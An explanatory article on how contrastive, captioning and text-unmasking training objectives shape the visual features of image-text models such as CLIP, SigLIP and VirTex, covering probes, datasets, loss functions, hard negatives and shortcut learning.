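# How contrastive, captioning and text-unmasking objectives shape the visual features of image-text models

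## Image-text training and how the resulting features are tested

An image encoder is a neural network that turns an image into vectors, or lists of numbers, called the image's features. Researchers usually train an encoder once on a large collection of images, a stage called pretraining, and then reuse it for other tasks, such as telling bird species apart or outlining the objects in a street scene. This reuse is called transfer.

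For years the usual pretraining task was to sort photographs into a fixed list of categories. Models can also learn from images paired with text. Desai and Johnson (2020) argue in *VirTex* that a caption carries more information per image than a category label, because one sentence can mention several objects, their attributes and what they are doing. Captions are also simpler to collect, since nobody has to draw up a list of categories first.

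### What an image encoder produces

Two designs account for nearly all the models discussed here. The first, ResNet-50, is a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image in many successive layers. It turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid of vectors, each with 2,048 numbers and tied to one region of the image. Averaging the 49 vectors gives a single vector for the whole image.

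The Vision Transformer, or ViT, cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. Its layers then update each vector with information from the others, learning how much weight each patch should give to every other patch. The number after the slash in a model's name is the patch width in pixels, so a ViT-B/32 has 49 region vectors for a 224-pixel image, the same number as ResNet-50. Patches 14 pixels wide give 256. To represent the whole image, some ViTs carry an extra vector alongside the patches and others average the region vectors. In the tests reported in *LeVLJEPA* (2026), a paper on image-text pretraining, the whole-image vector of a ViT-B/16 has 768 numbers.

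"Features" can mean one vector per image or one vector per region. Some training objectives act directly on the single vector, and others on the region vectors.

### One recipe, three objectives

Besides the image encoder, training on image-text pairs needs a text side, which processes or predicts text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Training adjusts the networks' weights to reduce the error on a task that involves both image and text, so the image encoder learns whatever visual information helps with the text task. Afterwards, researchers who want only the features discard the text side and keep the image encoder. Desai and Johnson did this, as did Sariyildiz, Perez and Larlus (2020) in *Learning Visual Representations with Caption Annotations*, who used the image encoder alone to test how well the features transfer to image classification.

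The objectives differ in the text task. Take a photo with the caption "a dog on a beach".

Contrastive training teaches a model to match each image with its own caption among all the captions in the batch, and each caption with its own image among all the images. The image encoder learns to move each image's vector closer to the vector of its own caption and away from the vectors of the other captions.

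In captioning, the model predicts the caption one token at a time. If the caption begins "a dog", the model predicts "a" from the photo alone, then "dog" from the photo and "a". The image encoder learns from every token that the photo makes easier to predict.

In text-unmasking, the model learns to predict a word hidden from a caption, as in "a ___ on a beach", using the photo and the remaining words. The image encoder's training signal comes only from the hidden words, and it is weak when the remaining words make them easy to guess.

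The best-known early examples are CLIP for contrastive training (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*), VirTex for captioning, and ICMLM for text-unmasking (Sariyildiz and colleagues). All three objectives are still in use. In *Masked Diffusion Captioning for Visual Feature Learning*, Feng, Wei and Owens (2025) revived text-unmasking by hiding a randomly chosen share of each caption, and obtained features competitive with those from captioning and contrastive training.

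### The tests

Papers use several tests to measure how good a set of features is, and a model that leads on one can trail on another.

The most common test is a linear probe. The tester freezes the image encoder, computes one vector for each labelled training image, and fits a linear classifier, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. With 2,048 numbers and 1,000 classes, the classifier has about two million weights. The result is usually top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the highest-scoring class is the right one. On PASCAL VOC, a small dataset where one photo can contain several kinds of object, papers instead report mean average precision, which is higher when photos that contain a class are ranked above those that do not. Because the classifier is so simple, a high score shows that the features already separate the classes with little further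 processing. A low score is harder to interpret, because the information may be missing or may be present in a form that a weighted sum of one averaged vector cannot extract.

An attention probe addresses the second possibility. It also leaves the encoder frozen, but it learns how much weight to give each region vector before classifying, so it can concentrate on the dog and ignore the sand. Papers often call it a MAP head, for multihead attention pooling. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compares the two probes on the same encoders. MAE, a ViT-B/16 pretrained without text to reconstruct hidden parts of images, reaches 67.7% on ImageNet with a linear probe and 75.6% with an attention probe. BYOL, a ResNet-50 also pretrained on images alone, goes from 74.3% to 75.1%. MAE therefore trails BYOL by 6.6 points with a linear probe but leads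 by 0.5 points with an attention probe.

The choice of probe also affects comparisons between image-text models. In *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too*, Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found that captioning encoders scored lower than contrastive ones with a linear probe, but that the gap almost vanished with an attention probe. They suggest that contrastive training may produce features suited to a linear probe because it ends in a linear step applied to one pooled vector, whereas the text side of a captioning model reads the region vectors directly. If so, a linear probe favours contrastive models. An attention probe has more weights to train, so part of its score comes from the probe rather than the features.

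Few-shot classification limits the labelled examples to a handful per class. Devillers, Choksi and colleagues (2021), in *Does language help generalization in vision models?*, averaged the vectors of one, five or ten images per class and used each average as the prototype of its class. They repeated this ten times with different random images. Tschannen and colleagues instead fitted a linear classifier on ten images per class. A high few-shot score means that images of one class already lie close together, so a few examples are enough to locate the class. The score does not predict how models rank when labels are plentiful. Radford and colleagues found that the best model outside CLIP with 16 examples per class was BiT-M, a ResNet, but Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2 beat it by almost five points on average when the classifiers used all the labels.

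Zero-shot classification uses no labelled images. With a contrastive model, the tester turns each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", encodes it with the model's text encoder, and assigns the image to the class whose text vector is closest to the image's. The best CLIP model classified 76.2% of ImageNet images correctly this way. Unlike the tests above, zero-shot classification can show that a model has linked what is in an image to the words for it. But the score also depends on the text encoder and the wording of the phrases. Radford and colleagues gained almost five points on ImageNet from better phrasing alone, partly because bare class names can be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has one class for the construction crane and another for the bird. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports that, beyond a certain size, a larger text encoder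 lowers the average score over 30 zero-shot tasks. Captioning models can also classify without examples, by computing how probable each class name is as a caption, but they must repeat the computation for every class and every image. An image encoder without its text side cannot be tested this way unless someone trains a new text encoder to match it.

In fine-tuning, the tester attaches a new output layer and continues training the whole encoder on the new task instead of keeping its features frozen. People often use encoders this way in practice, and it usually gives the highest accuracy. MAE, for example, reaches 83.6% with fine-tuning, compared with 67.7% with a linear probe. But the new training can hide what pretraining failed to supply. In Desai and Johnson's results on iNaturalist 2018, a dataset of 8,142 plant and animal species, a ResNet-50 trained on the task from random weights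 reached 61.4%, compared with 65.2% for one pretrained on ImageNet labels. Most of that 65.2% is therefore not evidence about the pretraining. Radford and colleagues preferred linear probes partly for this reason.

The last test trains a decoder, a network that writes text, on top of the frozen features, and scores it on captioning images, answering questions about them or reading the text in them. Of the frozen tests, this is the closest to how multimodal language models use an image encoder. A good score shows that the region vectors hold the details these tasks need, but not that the details are easy to read out, because the decoder can be large. The one Tschannen and colleagues trained from scratch had 248 million weights. The choice of decoder also affects comparisons between encoders. In their captioning tests, a captioning encoder's lead over a contrastive one shrank when they attached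 both to a frozen GPT-2, an older language model.

An encoder that is good at naming objects is not necessarily good for answering questions about images. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) pretrained contrastive encoders for increasing lengths of time and then trained a language model together with each. Longer pretraining raised the linear-probe score on ImageNet from 80.4% to 84.4%, but the combined model answered questions about images best when its encoder had been pretrained for the shortest time.

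### The datasets

The text paired with images varies at least as much as the tests do. Paid annotators write the captions in curated datasets, while web datasets use whatever text appeared near the image online, often alt-text, the description in a web page's code that replaces an image for readers who cannot see it. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues, 2022) compares several of these datasets. ImageNet-1k, which has labels but no captions, is both a pretraining set and the most common test. The linear probe in *CoRe* (2026), for example, uses all of its training images.

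| Dataset | Images | Text per image | Typical text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 118,000 for training | five captions by annotators | "A man rides a giant wave on his surfboard." | Desai and Johnson; Santurkar and colleagues |
| Visual Genome | about 108,000 | about fifty captions by annotators | descriptions of the scene | Sariyildiz and colleagues |
| ImageNet-1k | 1,281,167 for training | one of 1,000 labels | "crane" | *CoRe* |
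| Conceptual Captions | 3.3 million | one cleaned alt-text | "cricket players with the trophy after victory over country at sports facility." | Santurkar and colleagues |
| YFCC | 99.2 million | title from the photo-sharing site Flickr | sometimes only a file name | Santurkar and colleagues; Radford and colleagues |
| CLIP's training set | 400 million pairs | one text from the web | usually a full sentence | Radford and colleagues |

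COCO's annotators had to describe only the important parts of the picture, use no proper names and write at least eight words, so their captions are uniform and literal. Conceptual Captions kept only 0.2% of the material gathered for it and replaced names with general terms, so that "Justin Timberlake" became "pop artist". YFCC had no such cleaning. When Radford and colleagues kept only the photos with natural English titles or descriptions, 15 million of its images remained. People who post a photo rarely restate what anyone can see in it, so a picture of a dog might be titled "Finally some sun!", which is of little use for learning what a dog looks like. For CLIP, Radford and colleagues searched the web for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 pairs per query, to cover many subjects. They did not release the collection.

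### Why the famous models cannot settle the question

On an ImageNet linear probe, the best CLIP model scores 85.4%, VirTex 53.8% and the better of two ICMLM variants 51.9%. The gap of more than thirty points can't be credited to contrastive training alone, because the models also differ in data, amount of training and architecture. CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs, while VirTex and these ICMLM models learned from 118,000 COCO photographs with five captions each. CLIP therefore had about 3,400 times as many images and nearly 700 times as many pairs. Its 32 passes through the data amount to 12.8 billion image presentations, 100 times VirTex's 128 million. The best CLIP model is also a large ViT, while the other two are ResNet-50s.

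Using the same architecture removes only the last of these differences. Devillers and colleagues compared CLIP, VirTex and ICMLM, all with ResNet-50 encoders, and found that CLIP generalised better than the other two. They suggested that predicting the exact words of varied captions is a hard task that scales badly. That may be right, but CLIP's much larger training set would also explain the result. Comparing VirTex with ICMLM is fairer, since both can use COCO and a ResNet-50, but ICMLM still relied on BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of text, while VirTex trained its text model from scratch.

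The training data may matter as much as the objective. Santurkar and colleagues applied the same contrastive image-text training to different datasets. The resulting features transferred better than those of a matched method trained on images alone when the dataset was about 100,000 images from COCO, but worse when it was the same number from Conceptual Captions or YFCC.

Separating the two influences requires a matched comparison, which changes only the objective and holds data, compute and model size equal. Tschannen and colleagues ran one on a billion image-text pairs from the web, using a captioning model with 192 million weights and a contrastive model with 197 million. The two needed almost the same computing time per image. In 2026, Brown and colleagues compared contrastive training, two forms of captioning and an image-only method, using the same encoder design, image pool and amount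 of compute for each.

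## Contrastive training on web image-text pairs

Radford and colleagues built CLIP by simplifying ConVIRT, an earlier contrastive method for medical images, and training it on far more data. They first tried captioning in the style of VirTex, but switched because contrastive training reached the same zero-shot accuracy with much less computation. They reasoned that matching an image to a whole text is easier than predicting the text's exact words.

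### From pairs to a loss

Radford and colleagues collected CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs using 500,000 search queries. They started with every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, then added pairs of words that often occur together, the names of frequently searched Wikipedia articles, and the remaining entries of WordNet, a lexical database. The average query supplied about 800 pairs, well below the limit of 20,000 per query. The breadth of subjects in the queries affects the features because, in contrastive training, the other texts in a batch determine what the image encoder has to learn.

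CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder, both from random weights. The image encoder is a ResNet or a ViT, and the text encoder is a Transformer. The base text encoder has 12 layers and 63 million weights, and it processes at most 76 tokens. Each encoder condenses its input into one vector. In CLIP's ResNets, a small attention layer replaces the usual averaging and learns how much weight to give each region vector. The text encoder uses its output at the end-of-text marker.

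A linear projection (a learned matrix) then maps each vector into a shared space, where image and text vectors have the same number of dimensions. CLIP scales every vector to length 1, so the dot product of an image vector and a text vector equals the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

For a batch of N pairs, CLIP computes the cosine of every image with every text, which gives an N by N table with the true pairs on its diagonal. At CLIP's batch size of 32,768, the table has more than a billion entries. Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine of image $i$ and text $j$, and $\tau$ for the temperature, a positive number that CLIP learns along with its other weights. The loss is

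$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability the model gives to the correct text for image $i$ among all texts in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability of the correct image for text $i$. Each gives an ordinary classification loss (cross-entropy), computed along the rows of the table in one case and the columns in the other. Radford and colleagues compare each batch to a classification dataset with 32,768 classes and one example per class. Many papers call this loss InfoNCE.

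### One photo and three captions

Suppose the same photo of the dog is in a batch of three, and its vector has a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption, 0.25 with "a dog on grass" and 0.10 with "a red car". These cosines are invented, but the temperature of 0.07 is CLIP's initial value.

| Caption | Cosine | Cosine ÷ 0.07 | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a dog on a beach" (its own) | 0.30 | 4.29 | 72.7 | 0.646 |
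| "a dog on grass" | 0.25 | 3.57 | 35.6 | 0.317 |
| "a red car" | 0.10 | 1.43 | 4.2 | 0.037 |

The matching probability is about 0.65, and the photo's loss is the negative logarithm of that, about 0.44. If an unrelated caption with a cosine of 0.10 replaces "a dog on grass", the matching probability rises to 0.90 and the loss falls to about 0.11, although the photo and its own caption are unchanged.

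The learning signal also shrinks without the grass caption. A gradient step on the loss pulls the photo's vector towards its own caption with a strength proportional to one minus the matching probability, and pushes it away from every other caption in proportion to that caption's probability. With the grass caption in the batch, the total push is 0.354. Nearly 90% of it comes from the grass caption, and the image encoder can reduce that part only by representing something that distinguishes a beach from grass. Without the grass caption, the total push drops to 0.103, and the encoder can reduce it by representing the dog, the beach or anything else that rules out the unrelated captions. An image encoder therefore learns a detail roughly in proportion to how often that detail separates a pair from the others in the batch.

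The temperature sets how strongly the loss concentrates on close competitors. At 0.07, the push from "a dog on grass" is 8.5 times the push from "a red car". At 0.01, it would be about three million times as strong. The loss needs some such scaling because a cosine can't exceed 1. If all 32,767 wrong captions in a full batch had a cosine of 0.10 with the photo, its loss would be 7.5 at a temperature of 0.07, not far below the 10.4 of random guessing, and almost zero at 0.01. Training can therefore reduce the loss by lowering the temperature. Radford and colleagues had to prevent the temperature from falling below 0.01 to keep training stable.

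### Which details separate pairs

Naming a detail in the captions is therefore not enough to make a model learn it. Tonmoy (2026), in *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, tested this on a model trained to match audio clips with texts. The model recognised the emotion in a speaker's voice 21.1% of the time without labelled examples. Further training on 29,428 clips whose captions all named an emotion or a vocal sound such as laughter left the score at 21.0%. Further training on 7,442 clips of actors speaking the same twelve sentences in six emotions raised it to 50.8%.

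Tonmoy argues that the ducks distinguish a caption such as "a man yelling, ducks nearby" from the others, so the model can match the clip without representing the yelling. The actors' clips often differ only in the voice. But acted speech also differs from the other recordings in many ways besides its captions, so Tonmoy kept the 29,428 recordings and replaced their captions with a small number of repeated ones that differed mainly in emotion. This raised the score by 8.9 points. The captions therefore explain part of the effect, but the 29.7-point gain from the actors' clips must have other causes too.

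For images, the same rule favours the names of objects. In *SuperCLIP*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched ten million web captions and found 333 that mention both a man and a newspaper. Only six of these also contain "real" or "statue", which would distinguish a person from a sculpture. At that rate, about one in 5,000 batches of 32,768 captions would contain two with these distinguishing words. Of the 219 captions that mention a bear and a river, two specify whether the bear is in or out of the water.

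They also found the bias in a trained CLIP. When they averaged its similarity scores between COCO photos and about 1,000 words from the captions, the highest-scoring words included "zebras", "giraffes" and "kites". They then trained a new model with an additional loss, in which a single linear layer on the image encoder predicts which tokens occur in the caption, with more weight on rare tokens. In this model, words such as "sleeping", "beside" and "inside" moved into the top twenty. With a ViT-B and the same 512 million training samples, the linear-probe score on ImageNet rose from 75.6% to 77.1%. On PASCAL segmentation, where the model labels every pixel, the score after fine-tuning rose from 57.8 to 65.5. Both models were trained on the same captions, so the contrastive loss alone had left some of the captions' information unused.

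### Batch size and hard negatives

Negatives are the unpaired texts in a batch, and hard negatives are those that nearly fit the image, like "a dog on grass". A larger batch contains more hard negatives by chance. In *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?* (2026), CLIP trained on Conceptual Captions reached 9.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet at a batch size of 1,024 and 10.4% at 4,096. Batch size also affects the image features. When Zhao and colleagues trained CLIP at batch sizes from about 1,000 to 32,000, smaller batches lowered its linear-probe score. Adding the word-prediction loss kept the score stable. *LeVLJEPA*, which trains on image-text pairs without negatives, is also largely insensitive to batch size.

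There is a mathematical side to this dependence. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives the relation

$$I(\text{image vector};\,\text{text vector}) \ge \log N - L$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much one vector reveals about the other. Even a loss of zero guarantees only log N of shared information, which for CLIP's batch is 15 bits. That is just enough to pick one text out of 32,768. Once an encoder can do that reliably, the loss gives it little incentive to represent anything else in the picture.

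Adding hard negatives may take fewer resources than enlarging the batch, but it helps only in a narrow range of quantities. *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?* reports that, at batch size 4,096, adding 128 artificial negatives raised the score from 10.4% to 11.0%, while adding 1,024 cut it to 4.3%. When a negative is made by altering a caption, the new caption may also still be true of the image. *FineGen* (2026), a method for building image-text datasets, therefore checks each altered caption against the image, and gives the example of changing "a happy dog" to "a playful dog".

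Ordinary batches also contain negatives that correctly describe the image. Suppose the dog photo's batch includes another photo with the caption "a dog at the seaside". Both captions fit the dog photo, so a model that scored captions only by meaning would give each a probability of at most one half, and the loss for that photo could not fall below log 2, or 0.69. To reach a lower loss, the encoders must use something that distinguishes the photo's own caption, such as a link between its wording and a watermark in the photo.

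Gao, Kumar and colleagues (2026) derived the general case in *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining*. If $m$ texts in the batch fit the image, the loss cannot fall below $\log m$ through meaning alone. They split the training signal into a part that favours all the fitting texts equally and a part that favours the paired text over the other fitting ones. The second part grows relative to the first as the batch grows. By their formula, one other fitting text is enough to make the two parts about equal at the start of training.

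Chest X-rays are an extreme case, because a phrase like "no pleural effusion" is true of many patients. With a batch of 128, zero-shot accuracy rose and then fell while the training loss kept dropping. The model's score for locating an enlarged heart fell from 0.394 to 0.213 as its attention drifted to markers and medical devices. With a batch of 1,024, it learned almost nothing. Gao and colleagues reproduced both failures with computer-generated pictures of simple objects whose descriptions overlapped in the same way, so the failures are not specific to medical images. They argue that large batches work on web data because a web caption rarely fits another image. A larger batch therefore helps CLIP as long as it adds captions that nearly fit an image faster than it adds captions that are also true of it.

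### One vector for the whole image

The contrastive loss uses a single vector per image, pooled from the region vectors, which are trained only through it. For a photo of a dog on a beach, nothing in the loss ties the word "beach" to the region that shows sand. The information about the beach could be stored in the dog's region or spread across all regions, as long as the pooled vector is similar to the caption's vector.

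A single vector also causes trouble when several captions describe one image. *SmartCLIP* (2025) gives the example of an image with two captions, one mentioning a bear and a pen and the other mentioning the bear and some paper. Training pulls the image vector towards both text vectors, and the image vector tends to lose the pen and the paper, which each appear in only one caption. This mainly affects curated datasets like COCO, since CLIP's data has only one text per image.

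Long captions raise a similar problem because they usually open with a sentence that summarizes the image. In *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately Long-CLIP, a CLIP model fine-tuned on long captions, retrieves the image that matches a long description. Accuracy fell by 9.7 points when they swapped the opening sentence with the fourth, and by 17.1 points when they removed it. The summary is enough to match most pairs, so the model learned little from the rest of the caption during training. When they left out the summary during training and sampled from the remaining sentences, retrieval improved and depended less on sentence order. By the same logic, contrastive training gives a model little pressure to represent word order, since a batch seldom contains the same words in two different orders.

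### Shortcuts

A shortcut here is a feature that is easy to learn and enough to match images with text, but leaves out much of what the two have in common. In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) added one deliberately. They gave each photo in a dataset its own number, wrote it across the top of the photo in handwritten digits, and added the same digits to the end of its captions. They then fine-tuned CLIP on the altered data and trained a smaller contrastive model, VSE++, on it from scratch. The scores below are the percentage of ordinary COCO photos for which the model ranked a correct caption first, with no digits in the photos or captions.

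| Training data and loss | CLIP, fine-tuned | VSE++, from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| No digits | 63.8 | 42.2 |
| Digits in photos and captions | 13.6 | 0.0 |
| Digits, with an added caption-reconstruction loss | 18.9 | 3.9 |

When the test photos and captions also carried digits, both models matched them perfectly. Digits on only one side, which are useless for matching, did little or no harm, so the digits had not simply hidden the scene. VSE++ had learned to read numbers and nothing else useful, and CLIP had lost part of its earlier knowledge. The added loss, which requires the text vector to preserve the caption's meaning, recovered only a little of the difference. Another remedy, which disturbs the features the model currently relies on, raised CLIP from 13.9% to 23.4% in a separate set of runs but left VSE++ at zero.

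Web datasets don't number their images as the experiment did, and the experiment scored only the pooled vectors, though the region vectors may have kept more of the scene. Still, the result shows that a contrastive model can reach a very low loss without learning most of what its captions describe. Bleeker and colleagues also present a theorem that when an image has several captions, contrastive training yields features that keep only what is needed to match one caption, and never everything that all the captions mention.

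Other theoretical results look more favourable. *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics* (2025) shows that minimising the contrastive loss amounts to finding approximately sufficient features. Features are sufficient if, once they are known, the rest of the image adds nothing that would help predict its text. *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables* (2025) proves a related result for CLIP under certain assumptions about the encoders.

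These results are compatible with the digit experiment. In the altered training data, the number alone identifies a photo's captions, so a feature that records only the number is already sufficient. How useful the guarantee is therefore depends on the data. If no simple mark links an image to its text, sufficient features must contain much more of the scene. The guarantee does not cover details that no text mentions, and nothing in the loss preserves them. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* notes that the loss does not explicitly remove them either, and that they disappear only because of the encoders' limited capacity and side effects of training, such as noise. Some may therefore remain in the features.

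### The sigmoid loss

The softmax, as people call the fraction in CLIP's loss, makes all the texts in a batch compete for one image. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced that competition with a separate yes-or-no decision for each image-text pair. Their model is SigLIP, and its loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{ij}(t\,s_{ij}+b)}}$$

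Here $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for any other, $t$ is a learned multiplier that replaces $1/\tau$, and $b$ is a learned bias. The loss includes a bias because wrong pairs vastly outnumber true ones. A batch of about 16,000 true pairs has 268 million wrong ones. Training starts with $t$ at 10 and $b$ at −10, which gives a pair with a cosine of 0 a matching probability of about 1 in 22,000, close to the true proportion of matches. If $b$ started at 0, that probability would be one half, and the first steps would mostly correct that error. In a test with a batch of about 8,000, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 63.0% with $b$ starting at −10 and 61.7% with $b$ starting at 0.

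In the worked example, removing the grass caption weakened the pull between the photo and its own caption. Under the sigmoid loss, that pull depends only on the cosine between the photo and that caption, and the push from each wrong caption depends on that caption's cosine with the photo. Hard negatives still supply most of the signal. Because the loss is a sum over pairs, Zhai and colleagues could test this by leaving out chosen negatives. Dropping negatives at random lowered accuracy, and keeping only the easiest did not work at all, but keeping only the hardest almost preserved accuracy. They froze the image encoder in this experiment, so strictly the result concerns what the text encoder learns from.

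When Zhai and colleagues trained both the image and text encoders, the sigmoid loss gave better zero-shot accuracy than the softmax at batch sizes below about 32,000. The sigmoid peaked at about 32,000, while the softmax peaked at about 98,000, with a best score no higher than the sigmoid's. Accuracy fell for both at a batch size of 307,000. Larger batches mean fewer weight updates for the same number of examples, which the researchers found to be a disadvantage in short training runs. A caption is also more likely to fit several images in a batch as the batch grows.

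Chips can compute the sigmoid loss in blocks, without any of them holding the full N by N table, so four chips could handle a batch of 4,096 with this loss but only 2,048 with the softmax. Models trained with the sigmoid loss also continued to outperform those trained with the softmax when some of the images, texts or pairings were deliberately scrambled.

The sigmoid loss changes much less about what the image encoder has to represent. It still compares one vector per image with one per text and treats every unpaired text as wrong, an assumption that Zhai and colleagues themselves call "noisy and imperfect". Lavoie and colleagues found that SigLIP and its successor SigLIP 2, which combines several losses, relied on the opening words of a caption even more than CLIP did. Adding Zhao and colleagues' word-prediction loss raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet by 3.7 points for SigLIP, from 60.4%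 to 64.1%, and by 3.0 points for CLIP, which suggests that the two contrastive losses leave a similar amount of the captions' information unused.

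## Captioning training on small curated datasets

In contrastive training, the details an image encoder has to represent depend on the other texts in the batch. A captioning model instead predicts the words of the image's own caption one by one, so its task is the same at any batch size. VirTex is convenient for studying captioning because Desai and Johnson trained the whole model from random weights on COCO's 118,000 photographs. Whatever its image encoder learned came from those photos and their captions.

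### From image regions to words

VirTex has a ResNet-50 image encoder and two Transformer decoders. The ResNet-50 turns a photo into a 7 by 7 grid of region vectors, and a learned matrix adapts these 49 vectors for the decoders. The forward decoder predicts the caption from left to right and the backward decoder from right to left, both using a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens.

A decoder layer updates each token's vector in three steps. Self-attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, while a mask hides later ones. Cross-attention then adds a weighted average of the 49 region vectors, with weights that depend on the token. Finally, a small fully connected network processes the result. After the last layer, a linear layer scores every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the best VirTex model, each decoder has one wide layer, with 2,048 numbers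 per token.

Write the caption as tokens $c_1,\dots,c_T$, with a start marker $c_0$ and an end marker $c_{T+1}$. For an image $I$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T+1}\log p(c_t \mid c_0,\dots,c_{t-1}, I;\,\phi_f,\theta)\;-\;\sum_{t=0}^{T}\log p(c_t \mid c_{t+1},\dots,c_{T+1}, I;\,\phi_b,\theta)$$

The first sum covers the forward decoder, with weights $\phi_f$, and the second covers the backward decoder, with weights $\phi_b$. The image encoder's weights $\theta$ appear in both, so the encoder learns from twelve predictions for a five-word caption. During training, each decoder receives the true neighbouring words rather than its own predictions, so it can make all its predictions for a caption in one pass.

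The decoder's prediction errors reach the image encoder through cross-attention. If the decoder gives the correct token a probability of 0.6, the error on that token's score is 0.4. This error flows back through the output layer to the weighted average of region vectors, then through the individual regions into the ResNet's filters. Regions with more weight receive more of the correction, so if the decoder puts most of its weight on the dog's region while predicting "dog", that region receives most of it. Contrastive training has no such route because it sends every correction through one pooled vector. In examples that Desai and Johnson plotted, the decoder's weights fell on the relevant part of the photo for words such as "shoes", "road" and "riding".

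Training ran for 500,000 steps of 256 images, or about 1,080 passes through the photos. Desai and Johnson mirrored photos at random and swapped "left" and "right" in the captions of the mirrored ones.

### Which words teach the image encoder

Some words in a caption contribute much more than others. Below are invented probabilities for the words of the earlier caption, "a dog on a beach", from the forward decoder and from a language model that has read the same preceding words but can't see the photo.

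| Token to predict | Probability without the photo | Probability with the photo | Loss with the photo | Loss the photo saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| "dog" | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 3.40 |
| "on" | 0.20 | 0.22 | 1.51 | 0.10 |
| "a" | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| "beach" | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 2.53 |
| end of caption | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.03 |

The photo lowers the total loss by 6.14, and 97% of that reduction comes from "dog" and "beach". The word "on" has the largest remaining loss, but better features would barely reduce it, since the annotator could equally have written "at" or "near". Training on this word still updates the image encoder, though the updates have little to do with what the photo shows. Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Knowing When to Look*, warned that such updates from non-visual words can weaken the visual signal. They built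 a captioning model that adjusts how much it relies on the image for each word. It relied more on the image for "white", "bird" and "red", and less for "of" and for "sign" after "a red stop".

"Sign" is a visible object, but the preceding words make it easy to predict. This happens more often later in a caption. Suppose the caption continues "next to the ocean". After "a dog on a beach next to the", a language model might give "ocean" a probability of 0.35 without the photo and 0.55 with it. Seeing the photo therefore lowers the loss by only 0.45, compared with 3.40 for "dog", although the ocean is just as visible. The backward decoder helps because it predicts "ocean" first, using only the photo and the end marker.

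*Quantifying the amount of visual information used by neural caption generators* (Tanti, Gatt and Camilleri, 2018) measured this pattern in four small captioning models trained on COCO. It computed how strongly the probability of each word responds to small changes in the image's features. In nine-word captions, the response peaked at the second and ninth words, which are mostly nouns. The second peak was lower, although the ninth word is a noun more often (89% against 77%). The response also fell in a model that kept the image outside the recurrent network, which suggests that the decline comes from the growing predictability of the text and not only from the network gradually forgetting the image. The models used fixed image features, so the measurements show how much the text side uses the image and only indirectly what an image encoder would learn.

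### Semantic density

Desai and Johnson argue for captions over category labels because captions have higher semantic density, their term for the amount of meaning each training image supplies. They rank image-only contrastive methods lowest, since these train an encoder to give similar vectors to two altered versions of a photo without naming anything in it. Class labels rank next, followed by labels and outlines for every object, and then captions.

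From this they predicted that captions would produce good features from fewer images than other kinds of annotation, and would cost less to collect. To test the second prediction, they trained a separate ResNet-50 on the same COCO photographs for each kind of annotation. They scored the features with linear probes on PASCAL VOC (mean average precision) and ImageNet (top-1 accuracy).

| Supervision on COCO | Estimated worker hours | PASCAL VOC | ImageNet |
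|---|---|---|---|
| none (MoCo, an image-only method) | 0 | 63.3 | 41.1 |
| labels for 80 object classes | 11,100 | 86.2 | 46.2 |
| outlines of every object | 30,000 | 82.3 | 51.0 |
| one caption per image | 1,300 | 84.2 | 50.2 |
| five captions per image | 6,500 | 88.7 | 53.8 |

Five captions per image gave the best features and took an estimated little more than half as long to collect as class labels. One caption per image took less than an eighth as long as the labels, and the resulting features scored two points lower than label-trained features on PASCAL VOC but four points higher on ImageNet. Desai and Johnson extrapolated these times, using a median of 39.2 seconds per caption from a later dataset with a similar procedure and scaling the times for labels and outlines from figures published with COCO.

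### Fewer images than ImageNet

In its best-known result, VirTex scored 88.7 on PASCAL VOC after training on 118,000 captioned photos, while a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images scored 87.6. Desai and Johnson reported the VirTex checkpoint with the highest PASCAL VOC score, which favours VirTex on that test, so it is safer to conclude that VirTex matched the ResNet-50 there than that it did better.

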